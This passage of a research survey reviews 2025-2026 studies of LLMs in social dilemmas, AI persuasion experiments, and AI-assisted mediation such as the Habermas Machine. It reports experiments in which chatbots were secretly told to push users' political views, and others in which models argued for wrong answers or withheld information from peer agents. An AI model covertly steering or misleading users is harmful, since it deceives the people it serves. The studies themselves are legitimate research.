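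*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Nine models played a one-round prisoner's dilemma, and all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar its decisions were to its partner's, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%.

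The models' written reasoning for the change was mostly selfish. It regularly mentioned their own payoff and rarely the group's, and at higher reasoning effort their choices fit a payoff calculation more closely. Some models treated the score as the probability that their partner would make the same choice, and calculated that cooperating would then earn them more. Philosophers disagree about whether this argument is sound, since choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the other player to do so. GPT-5.4 mini rejected it and always defected. Kundu and colleagues collected only ten answers per condition, and some models responded even to scores that were random noise, so a similarity score would be an unreliable basis for cooperation in practice.

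The objection is weaker when the same players meet again. Suppose everyone in the public goods game contributes until someone keeps their points, after which nobody contributes again. Let *p* be the probability that each round is followed by another. The game then lasts 1/(1 − *p*) rounds on average, so a player who always contributes gets 200 per round and expects a total of 200/(1 − *p*). A player who keeps their points from the start gets 250 in the first round and 100 in each later round, for an expected total of 250 + 100*p*/(1 − *p*). Contributing earns more whenever *p* is above one-third.

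When the game is repeated, even a selfish player can do better by contributing, provided the others respond to what it does. If they will keep their points regardless, it does better to keep its own too.

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed, but several models cooperated at high rates in both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 seems more sensitive to the setting, since it almost always defected in Kundu and colleagues' one-round game but cooperated about 39% of the time in Affonso's mostly ten-round games.

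Li and Shirado told the models that future interaction was uncertain but withheld *p*, to prevent a last-round effect and to keep the models from relying on published advice about repeated games. That uncertainty could justify either choice, so the single-round trials can't show whether o1 misjudged its own interests.

The ten-round games are better evidence of a failure. The models were told after each round that they would play again with the same group, yet groups made up entirely of o1 still contributed only about 20% of the time. Each player may have been right to keep its points given what the others were doing, but together they earned far less than they could have, which is a poor result even if each cared only about its own points.

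In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models play copies of themselves in four repeated games of up to 500 rounds. They removed most of the uncertainty about the models' goal and whether play would continue by telling the models to aim for long-term reward and giving a 99% chance of another round. Under these conditions, cooperation can be worth much more than a single successful defection.

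The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with two rounds visible and 21% with 80. In another game, replacing 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of cooperation restored much of the lost cooperation, so the agents were reacting to past defections and not simply to a long prompt.

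Written reasoning often made the decline worse, perhaps because agents spent much of it listing past defections. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it. That comparison comes from the game in which Llama struggled most. In ten of the 28 combinations, agents that reasoned in writing cooperated at least 95% of the time at every history length tested beyond a single round. But where cooperation collapsed, the agents did poorly at the long-term goal in their prompt, so assuming they had a selfish goal doesn't excuse the collapse.

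### Ability and disposition

A low cooperation rate can therefore mean that a model misunderstood the game, or that it understood and chose to defect. A high rate is just as ambiguous. To test understanding, de Melo and colleagues used a harmony game, in which cooperating earns more than defecting whatever the other player does, so both generous and selfish players should cooperate every time.

The older models, including GPT-4o, cooperated only about 60% of the time. Some of their explanations showed them trying to match an uncooperative partner even though this lost them points. GPT-4o's generosity in Li and Shirado's game may therefore partly reflect a poor grasp of payoffs. The three newer models cooperated in every harmony game. They still did better than the older ones when de Melo and colleagues reduced their thinking, so some of the improvement seems to come from training rather than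 extra deliberation during the game.

Those three models behaved differently in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma. With a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise took the partner's facial expressions into account. All three had passed the harmony test, so the difference probably comes from their dispositions rather than a failure to understand the payoffs.

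A model's willingness to cooperate can also change while its mathematical ability stays nearly the same. Liu, Li and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about future rounds, taken only from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. In a trust game outside the training data, the rate rose from 35% to 100%. Its score on a mathematics test improved by only 2.3%. The researchers selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate.

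If disposition is the problem, an obvious remedy is to tell the model to pursue the group's interest. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to cooperate and maximize the whole system's revenue. The copies had tasks that required pieces of information held by the others. Sending a piece was free and the sender kept a copy, so an agent gained nothing by withholding it.

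OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked for what it needed and sent what others requested. The weaker o3-mini reached 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%. All three are reasoning models, so reasoning doesn't explain o3's low score.

To separate willingness from ability, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the program's result, so it could clearly identify what it needed and finish its tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%.

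This is the most direct evidence that a capable model can fail to cooperate even with an explicit group goal, but the test may not measure willingness alone. Automating the requests also reduced o3-mini's result from 50% to 17%, even though o3-mini had answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary game. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed or confused it.

The effective remedy depended on the problem. Models that handled the tasks poorly improved when the instructions spelled out what to ask for, send and submit. Models that withheld information despite being instructed to help the group shared more when each truthful reply earned the sender a small bonus.

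## Changing people's minds

Ruth has two ways to get Omar to give up the van. She can bargain, giving him the client list in exchange, or she can persuade him that the van will soon need a new engine. Persuasion works by lowering the value Omar puts on the van, and it doesn't require Ruth to give up anything.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes persuasion as communication that shapes, reinforces or changes people's beliefs, attitudes or behavior.

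In most experiments on AI persuasion, people rate their agreement with a statement, talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then rate the statement again. Researchers compare them with a control group that had no such conversation.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers wanted to know how much of a model's persuasiveness comes from its scale, meaning the computation used in its initial training, and how much from post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

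Commercial models differ in both scale and post-training, so the researchers gave the same post-training to open models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Among these models, each tenfold increase in scale added 1.8 points of persuasion on a 100-point scale. With commercial models included, the gain was 1.6 points.

Two versions of GPT-4o were about equal in scale but had different post-training. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The researchers estimated that a model with 100 times the computation of the largest models of the time would be only 3.2 points more persuasive than those models.

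Optimizing directly for persuasion also helped. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies per turn, and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This increased the open models' persuasive effect by 2.3 points. A small Llama model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points.

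Training the open models to imitate successful conversations made no significant difference. But in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found that training a small model to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.3 standard deviations. Their 835 participants read a neutral text, texts by GPT-4 or texts by one of three versions of the small model. The two studies differ on which method works, perhaps because one used conversations and the other single texts. In both, though, narrow training made a small model more persuasive, much as it taught Liu, Chen and colleagues' small model to haggle.

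Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also compared eight prompts. The best one, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that depend most on understanding an individual contributed little. Prompts for moral reframing, which means appealing to the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction, and giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point.

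The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation best predicted persuasion. It accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the study's conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

More claims also meant more errors. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The errors probably didn't persuade anyone. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

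However, a later study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), tested seven models on 19,145 people and found no overall benefit from the same information prompt. The prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT-5 less so. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by 20 percentage points with the plain prompt and by 11 with the information prompt.

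In Chen and colleagues' transcripts, the use of sources and numbers had no clear link to persuasion. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest link. But the suggestion could be a result of persuasion as much as a cause, since a chatbot may suggest a call only once the person seems to agree. Limiting how much information an AI can supply is a better test of whether information persuades.

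### Champion debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that test as part of a larger contest between AI and people. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the first three, the persuaders argued about ten UK policy issues, and the best human persuaders could win £1,000.

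| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

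The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues themselves. The coaching tool let 43 of them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterward they made about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly. The lead in the last row compares them only with the AI in the same experiment. By the same comparison, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching.

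The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. The researchers therefore added a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

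Most of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write in the time available. Slowing it down reduced its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the change in opinion correlated closely with the number of claims and less closely with the number of accurate claims, so listeners seem to have responded more to the number of claims than to their accuracy.

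The restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so we can't tell which of them mattered most. The slowed AI still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, who made four or five per conversation, yet it only matched them. This suggests that the number of claims wasn't all that counted. The debaters may have chosen better claims or used them better.

Text also suits an AI. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared material or type while waiting for a reply. In a spoken conversation, both sides would be limited to the speed of speech, so the AI's lead might shrink.

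In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise donations for the charity. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The stakes were also tiny, and canvassers normally work by voice.

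Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people made a new donation decision after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

### Hidden and repeated persuasion

People in these studies were paid to sit through an argument. To test AI persuasion outside that setting, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

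After four weeks, the researchers secretly told some people's chatbots to argue against the users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else kept an ordinary chatbot. Eight weeks later, some of the people with ordinary chatbots had one openly persuasive conversation about it.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it 21 points. The true covert effect on this measure could easily be zero. On a more sensitive three-question measure, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which is probably real but about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

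The problem was that the models seldom had a chance to persuade, though they were capable of it. The chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in a separate survey experiment both changed opinions on basic income substantially in one conversation. Five weeks into the covert persuasion, only a third of the people in that group had seen any mention of the policy, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app. By the end, 40% still hadn't seen a mention, and the policy had come up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

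Even when the chatbot brought up basic income, it had little effect. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the policy had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose habits gave it few, but their opinions moved no further. The passages about basic income were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some of the influence may also have worn off before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately.

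A chatbot's hidden slant can shift people's opinions when they discuss the subject with it. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid all participants to talk to a chatbot about social media and told some of the chatbots to present social media favorably. Opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later.

To get a larger effect, a company would have to raise its subject more often or argue harder, and users would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained version, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

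Repetition can also weaken persuasion when people have a chance to discover that a source is unreliable. Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people to answer a ten-question quiz correctly while a persuader pushed them toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding.

| Persuader was arguing for | Followed Claude | Followed a person |
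| --- | --- | --- |
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Either | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Claude's lead over human persuaders was largest when it argued for wrong answers, although most people still resisted. Its influence declined during the quiz, while the human persuaders' influence did not. The same persuader gave both good and bad advice, which gave people reason to trust it less as they went on, so the decline doesn't show that a consistently honest AI would also lose influence.

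Liu, Salvi and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded people by sounding more certain. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested a similar explanation on newer models and found that it didn't account for AI's lead over human persuaders. The models used fewer emphatic words than the humans did.

### Does reasoning help?

None of these experiments compared the same model's persuasiveness with reasoning on and off. Comparing models of different sizes is a poor substitute, because a larger model doesn't necessarily do more step-by-step reasoning. Scores on difficult exams don't predict persuasiveness well. Chen and colleagues note that xAI reported a score of 50.7% for Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, about double the score of OpenAI's o3. Yet Grok 4 was generally the least persuasive model in their experiments.

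In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), AI models were more persuasive when their private reasoning was shown to the targets, which were also AI models. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, cite that study for the broader claim that reasoning makes models more persuasive.

In part of the study, the target model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, and another model tried to talk it into a wrong answer. When the persuader's message included its reasoning, it succeeded about 21 percentage points more often. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the reasoning with other text:

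| Added to the persuader's argument | Targets persuaded |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Its own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| Its conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Most of the gain came from length, since padding worked nearly as well as reasoning, and repetition worked better. A person probably wouldn't find random text convincing.

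In the comparison closest to ordinary use, the persuader reasons but sends only its argument. On the same kind of questions, switching reasoning on changed the persuader's success rate by −8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for a small Hunyuan model. Reasoning had a clearer effect on the targets, making them harder to talk out of a correct answer.

Reasoning might still help a persuader work out what someone knows and wants. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game about three policy proposals. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target initially prefers C because it lacks some of the facts. It will choose B if it learns all of them, and A only if it learns two particular facts and not the others. The persuader therefore has to decide which facts to reveal.

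In the first experiment, the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts. It answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well when it could see the program's information and preferences, but no better than chance when it had to ask about them. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar gap in Zhang and colleagues' haggling experiment. It bargained almost perfectly when the other side's limit was known, but not when it had to act on probabilities.

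Yet o3 did better than human persuaders when the targets were people, although its lead was statistically clear only when it could see what the targets knew and valued. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around what is in their minds. People respond to rhetoric, and they may cooperate in ways the program did not. Because o3 is from 2025, newer models may do better when the target's knowledge and values are hidden. Still, the result shows that persuading someone is poor evidence that a model understands them.

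Reasoning also has mixed effects on how well a model interprets a persuasive conversation. *PerSo* (2026), a benchmark of persuasion dialogues, compares three versions of Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the largest version's accuracy at identifying emotions from 41% to 49%. But all three versions got slightly worse at identifying intentions, and results for predicting behavior were mixed.

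Direct training again looks like the more reliable way to improve persuasion. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had models try to change the stance of a small Llama model by choosing what information to reveal. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was among the strongest persuaders. But after reinforcement learning on the task, a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters persuaded about as well as much larger models. The targets were again AI models, so neither result shows how well the models would persuade people.

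### When others are arguing too

The experiments with people had one persuader per conversation, and the control group heard no argument for either side. A public dispute involves competing persuaders. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a bypass, and residents' average support is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The campaigns for and against it use the same AI, which moves each person it talks to 13 points toward its side. If each campaign reaches a different half of the residents, average support rises to 63 in one half and falls to 37 in the other. The town's average is still 50, but the two halves are now 26 points apart.

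In Velez and colleagues' open conversations, the same chatbot readily argued either side, opposing whatever view each person held. The 21-point shift therefore includes both people who moved toward a basic income and people who moved away from it. An AI more persuasive than any human can help a campaign win, and so could give its owner power, but much of that advantage disappears once the opposing campaign has the same AI.

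The two halves of the town might react differently if each resident heard both campaigns. Suttle and Lillis studied a similar setting using only AI models. They took 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed and had AI advocates argue opposite sides before an AI judge. They also ran trials with a single advocate and found that hearing from both sides changed how persuadable the AI judges appeared to be. But unlike a judge, who has to rule for one side, residents who have heard both campaigns can go on disagreeing.

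Persuasion can also fade before a group acts together. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments, the AI's effect shrank by about 85% within months. Even if all the residents came to support the bypass after talking to an AI, many could change their minds again before construction began.

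## Helping other people reach agreement

The skills an AI mediator needs depend on the job. Suppose Ruth and Omar ask for help before going to court. A mediator could write down what they already agree on, such as that no client should lose a booking. It could find terms for a deal, which requires noticing that Ruth cares more about the van and Omar cares more about the client list. Or it could manage the conversation by keeping them on the subject and stepping in when they insult each other.

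Stating common ground depends on predicting which wording each person will accept. Finding terms for an agreement is the task most like a mathematics problem, at least once the mediator knows what both sides want. Managing a conversation depends mostly on timing and on noticing who is angry, confused or silent. A model could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others.

### The Habermas Machine

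Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine for the first job and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public deliberation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure has six steps:

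1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model uses the opinions to write many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model, the personalized reward model, predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings like ballots in an election and shows the group the leading statements.
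5. The people rank these statements themselves, then privately write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements. The people rank those too, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

The election compares statements in pairs, and a statement wins if it beats each of the others by majority vote. Suppose three of five residents want the bypass and two don't. The statements are "build it", "don't build it" and a compromise, "build it, but go around the wood", which both opponents rank second. If all three supporters prefer "build it" to the compromise, "build it" beats both of the others by three votes to two, although the opponents like it least. If one supporter prefers the compromise, the compromise beats both of the others by three votes to two.

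The voting rule therefore doesn't protect a minority by itself. A rule that chose the statement most acceptable to the least satisfied person would pick the compromise in both cases. The developers tried such rules in an earlier version. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that these rules have a drawback because they assume one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, so people might gain by exaggerating.

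### What the groups preferred

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, each with one member randomly chosen as the mediator. The mediators received training, and they earned a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

The human mediators were not professionals, and the comparison covered only first drafts, with no round of criticism. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

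Criticism improved the statements. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised version 64–68% of the time. To test whether people simply preferred the later version, the researchers ran another experiment in which one version of the machine was not given the criticisms. People ranked statements higher when they used the criticisms.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured the gap between the percentages of a group that agreed and disagreed with a position. In a group of five, the gap is 20 points for a three-to-two split and 60 for a four-to-one split, so one person joining the majority can widen it by 40 points. The gap grew by about 8 points on average, roughly equivalent to one person joining the majority in one out of every five groups.

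Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge, so something about the mediation mattered. It may not have been the use of an AI, because in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

The evidence on minorities is mixed. The researchers used a program that turns text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. The first statements gave their position a weight of 0.29, and the revised statements gave it 0.36. But people moved toward the majority, which grew in 29–32% of rounds, more often than toward the minority, which grew in 20–26%. The measure also captures only which way a statement leans, so it can't show whether a statement that leans toward the minority leaves out the minority's best argument.

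A virtual citizens' assembly in 2023 then used the machine with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. After deliberation, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Every group used the machine, so the results can't show whether ordinary discussion would have had the same effect.

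### Prediction more than reasoning

The Habermas Machine relies little on step-by-step reasoning. One model writes statements, another predicts which ones people will like, and a fixed rule counts those predicted preferences as votes. Both models are versions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind released in 2022, before reasoning models existed. When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements.

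The prediction model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model that was only prompted. Small models trained for haggling and persuasion had similar success. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old, and a current reasoning model might predict preferences better without special training. It might also write better candidates, for instance by proposing a route around the wood that nobody had suggested.

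Learned prediction may work better for some people than for others. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that a model may misinterpret people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. The system would then miscount their votes. The researchers suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct any errors.

They also discuss how to include far more people. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for common ground among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would be easier than checking one summary of a thousand opinions. However, a minority's point could be lost at each level, and looking for statements that most people endorse could produce bland ones. The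 researchers have not tested the method at this scale.

### Whether agreement is the right target

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the Habermas Machine is based on a misunderstanding of Habermas. Habermas thought participants should be open to agreement, but he called consensus "unattainable" and allowed for discussions that end without it. The machine always produces a winning statement, so a group can't conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable. It also keeps participants apart, so they never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. Palomo Hernández thinks this leaves out the exchange of reasons through which people work out what they want.

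In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can help deliberation but raises similar doubts about using it to generate consensus. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) summarizes Volpe's main worry as a conflict between optimizing for consensus and people's autonomy in discussion.

Some of Palomo Hernández's criticism fits the 2022 version of the machine better than the later one. He describes the machine's idea of fairness as maximizing the group's total satisfaction, which was one of the rules in the 2022 version, but the later machine counts rankings. He also says the machine treats preferences as formed outside the process, yet some participants changed their minds. His point about isolation still holds, because they did so after reading a summary, not after arguing with anyone.

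Tessler, Evans and colleagues reply that common ground can include a clear account of a dispute, in the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Zaghouani proposes a system that would require every statement to list the conflicts that remain, and would let participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them. To find out whose views shaped a clause, the system would rewrite it without one person's contribution and check what changed. Zaghouani offers this as a blueprint for testing, so it is not yet evidence that the approach works.

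The reply is good, but it makes high endorsement less impressive. All five residents might endorse the sentence "We agree that traffic on the high street is dangerous, and we disagree about whether a bypass is worth losing the wood," and the town would still have to decide whether to build. Endorsing a statement doesn't commit anyone to act, and nobody in the Habermas Machine experiments had to give anything up to carry out an agreement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe the machine's statements as proposals for people to accept or reject, and leave open whether people would give their honest opinions if real political stakes gave them a reason to exaggerate.

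### When AI delegates do the deliberating

The Habermas Machine still takes up its participants' time. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that saves people most of that time by letting AI delegates deliberate for them. A delegate interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion, propose a group statement and rank the statements other delegates propose. The site uses the same kind of election as the Habermas Machine to combine the rankings.

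When Low and colleagues analyzed the site, it had hosted 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that delegates wrote from their notes were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where identical texts score 1) than those written after an interview on the specific topic (0.649), although only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". The delegates may have written what the model usually produces on the subject instead of their users' views.

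Users could correct anything their delegate had written, but only eight of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through a delegate hosted by the site ever revised one. Users may not have checked what their delegates wrote, so the lack of corrections is weak evidence of accuracy.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of turning opinions into one statement. Two AI judges used each user's profile and opinion to decide whether a statement represented that user better than a baseline did. The judges also scored how specific and practical each statement was.

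| How the statement was written | Preferred to baseline, GPT judge / Claude judge | Practicality from 1 to 5, GPT judge / Claude judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model summarizes the majority's position (baseline) | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Delegates propose and rank statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model summarizes and is told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly practical, because naming a deadline or a responsible body loses some supporters. That is plausible, and the GPT judge's scores support it, but the Claude judge rated the specific statement nearly as representative as the delegates' own and much more practical. Nobody asked the users which statement they preferred.

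### A dispute with something to lose

Finding terms both sides will accept is harder to test, because the parties need conflicting interests and a reason to care about them. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) used a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer says the seller sent the wrong one, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies.

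The 164 sellers were people, and GPT-4o played every buyer. Each seller divided 100 points among the issues and could earn up to $3 for a deal that matched those priorities. Sellers who walked away earned nothing. Some disputes had no mediator, some had another online worker as the mediator, and some had an AI. For the AI mediator, a small version of GPT-5 decided when to step in and the full version wrote the message. Both kinds of mediator could see both sides' points.

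The most obvious trade is a refund in exchange for removing the buyer's review. The buyer put 57 points on getting a refund, while the average seller put 39 on refusing it and 30 on getting the review removed. GPT-5 suggested trades in 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators, who often said only that both sides would have to compromise.

This made no clear difference to the results. Disputes ended without a deal 47.3% of the time with the AI, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human mediator, and these differences could easily be due to chance. When the two sides' priorities differed more, disputes mediated by the AI tended to produce more joint points than those mediated by humans, but this pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

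There may have been little to gain from trades. Hale and Gratch measure the room for trades on a scale from 0, when both sides have identical priorities, to 1. A seller with exactly average priorities would score only about 0.08. The scoring also did not count some of GPT-5's proposed terms, such as store credit or who should pay for return shipping.

The clearest effect was on tone. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before the AI spoke to 0.18 afterward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and did not fall significantly in the other conditions. GPT-4.1 rated the messages, and its ratings matched people's fairly well for anger but hardly at all for fear or sadness. Calmer sellers were not significantly more likely to settle.

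The AI mediator in Yang and Nyarko's domain-name sales was more successful, but the participants already had a deal to fall back on and no grievance against each other. Neither experiment used professional mediators, and a $3 bonus matters much less to people than a business or a job.

### Keeping a conversation going

Some of the work of helping people reach agreement needs no insight into what they want. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls held in six middle-income countries. These polls survey people before and after an informed discussion. Stanford University's AI-assisted platform ran the discussions by video in groups of eight to ten. It controlled the speaking queue, nudged people who hadn't spoken, intervened when someone was uncivil and moved the group through its agenda. Tessler, Evans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by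 Gelauff and colleagues in which people rated discussions on the Stanford platform about as highly as those with human moderators.

A conversation can improve without bringing people closer together on the issue. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to word messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy. A system judged by consensus would have failed, but improving the conversation may be all that a moderator should attempt.

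### Whether better reasoning makes a better mediator

There is very little evidence on this question, and it comes from simulations. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 play all the parties in six exercises from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation. GPT-4.1 rated how much the parties agreed as they talked. The main measure is how much agreement rose between the first ten turns and the last ten.

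On one exercise, agreement rose by 9.3 percentage points with o4-mini as mediator, 9.0 with GPT-4.1 and 4.7 with Claude Sonnet 4. Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues emphasize that the best mediator, o4-mini, is a reasoning model, but GPT-4.1, which isn't one, came within 0.4 points. A gap that small on a single exercise can't support a conclusion, and the models also differ in many ways besides reasoning.

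A second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of working through steps, because both versions of the mediator used GPT-4.1. One version used two simple prompts to decide when to speak and what to say. The other first looked for misunderstandings, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and communication failures, then drafted three strategies and chose the best.

| How the simulated parties behaved | No mediator | Simple mediator | Mediator with extra steps |
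| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding contentious topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No assigned style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

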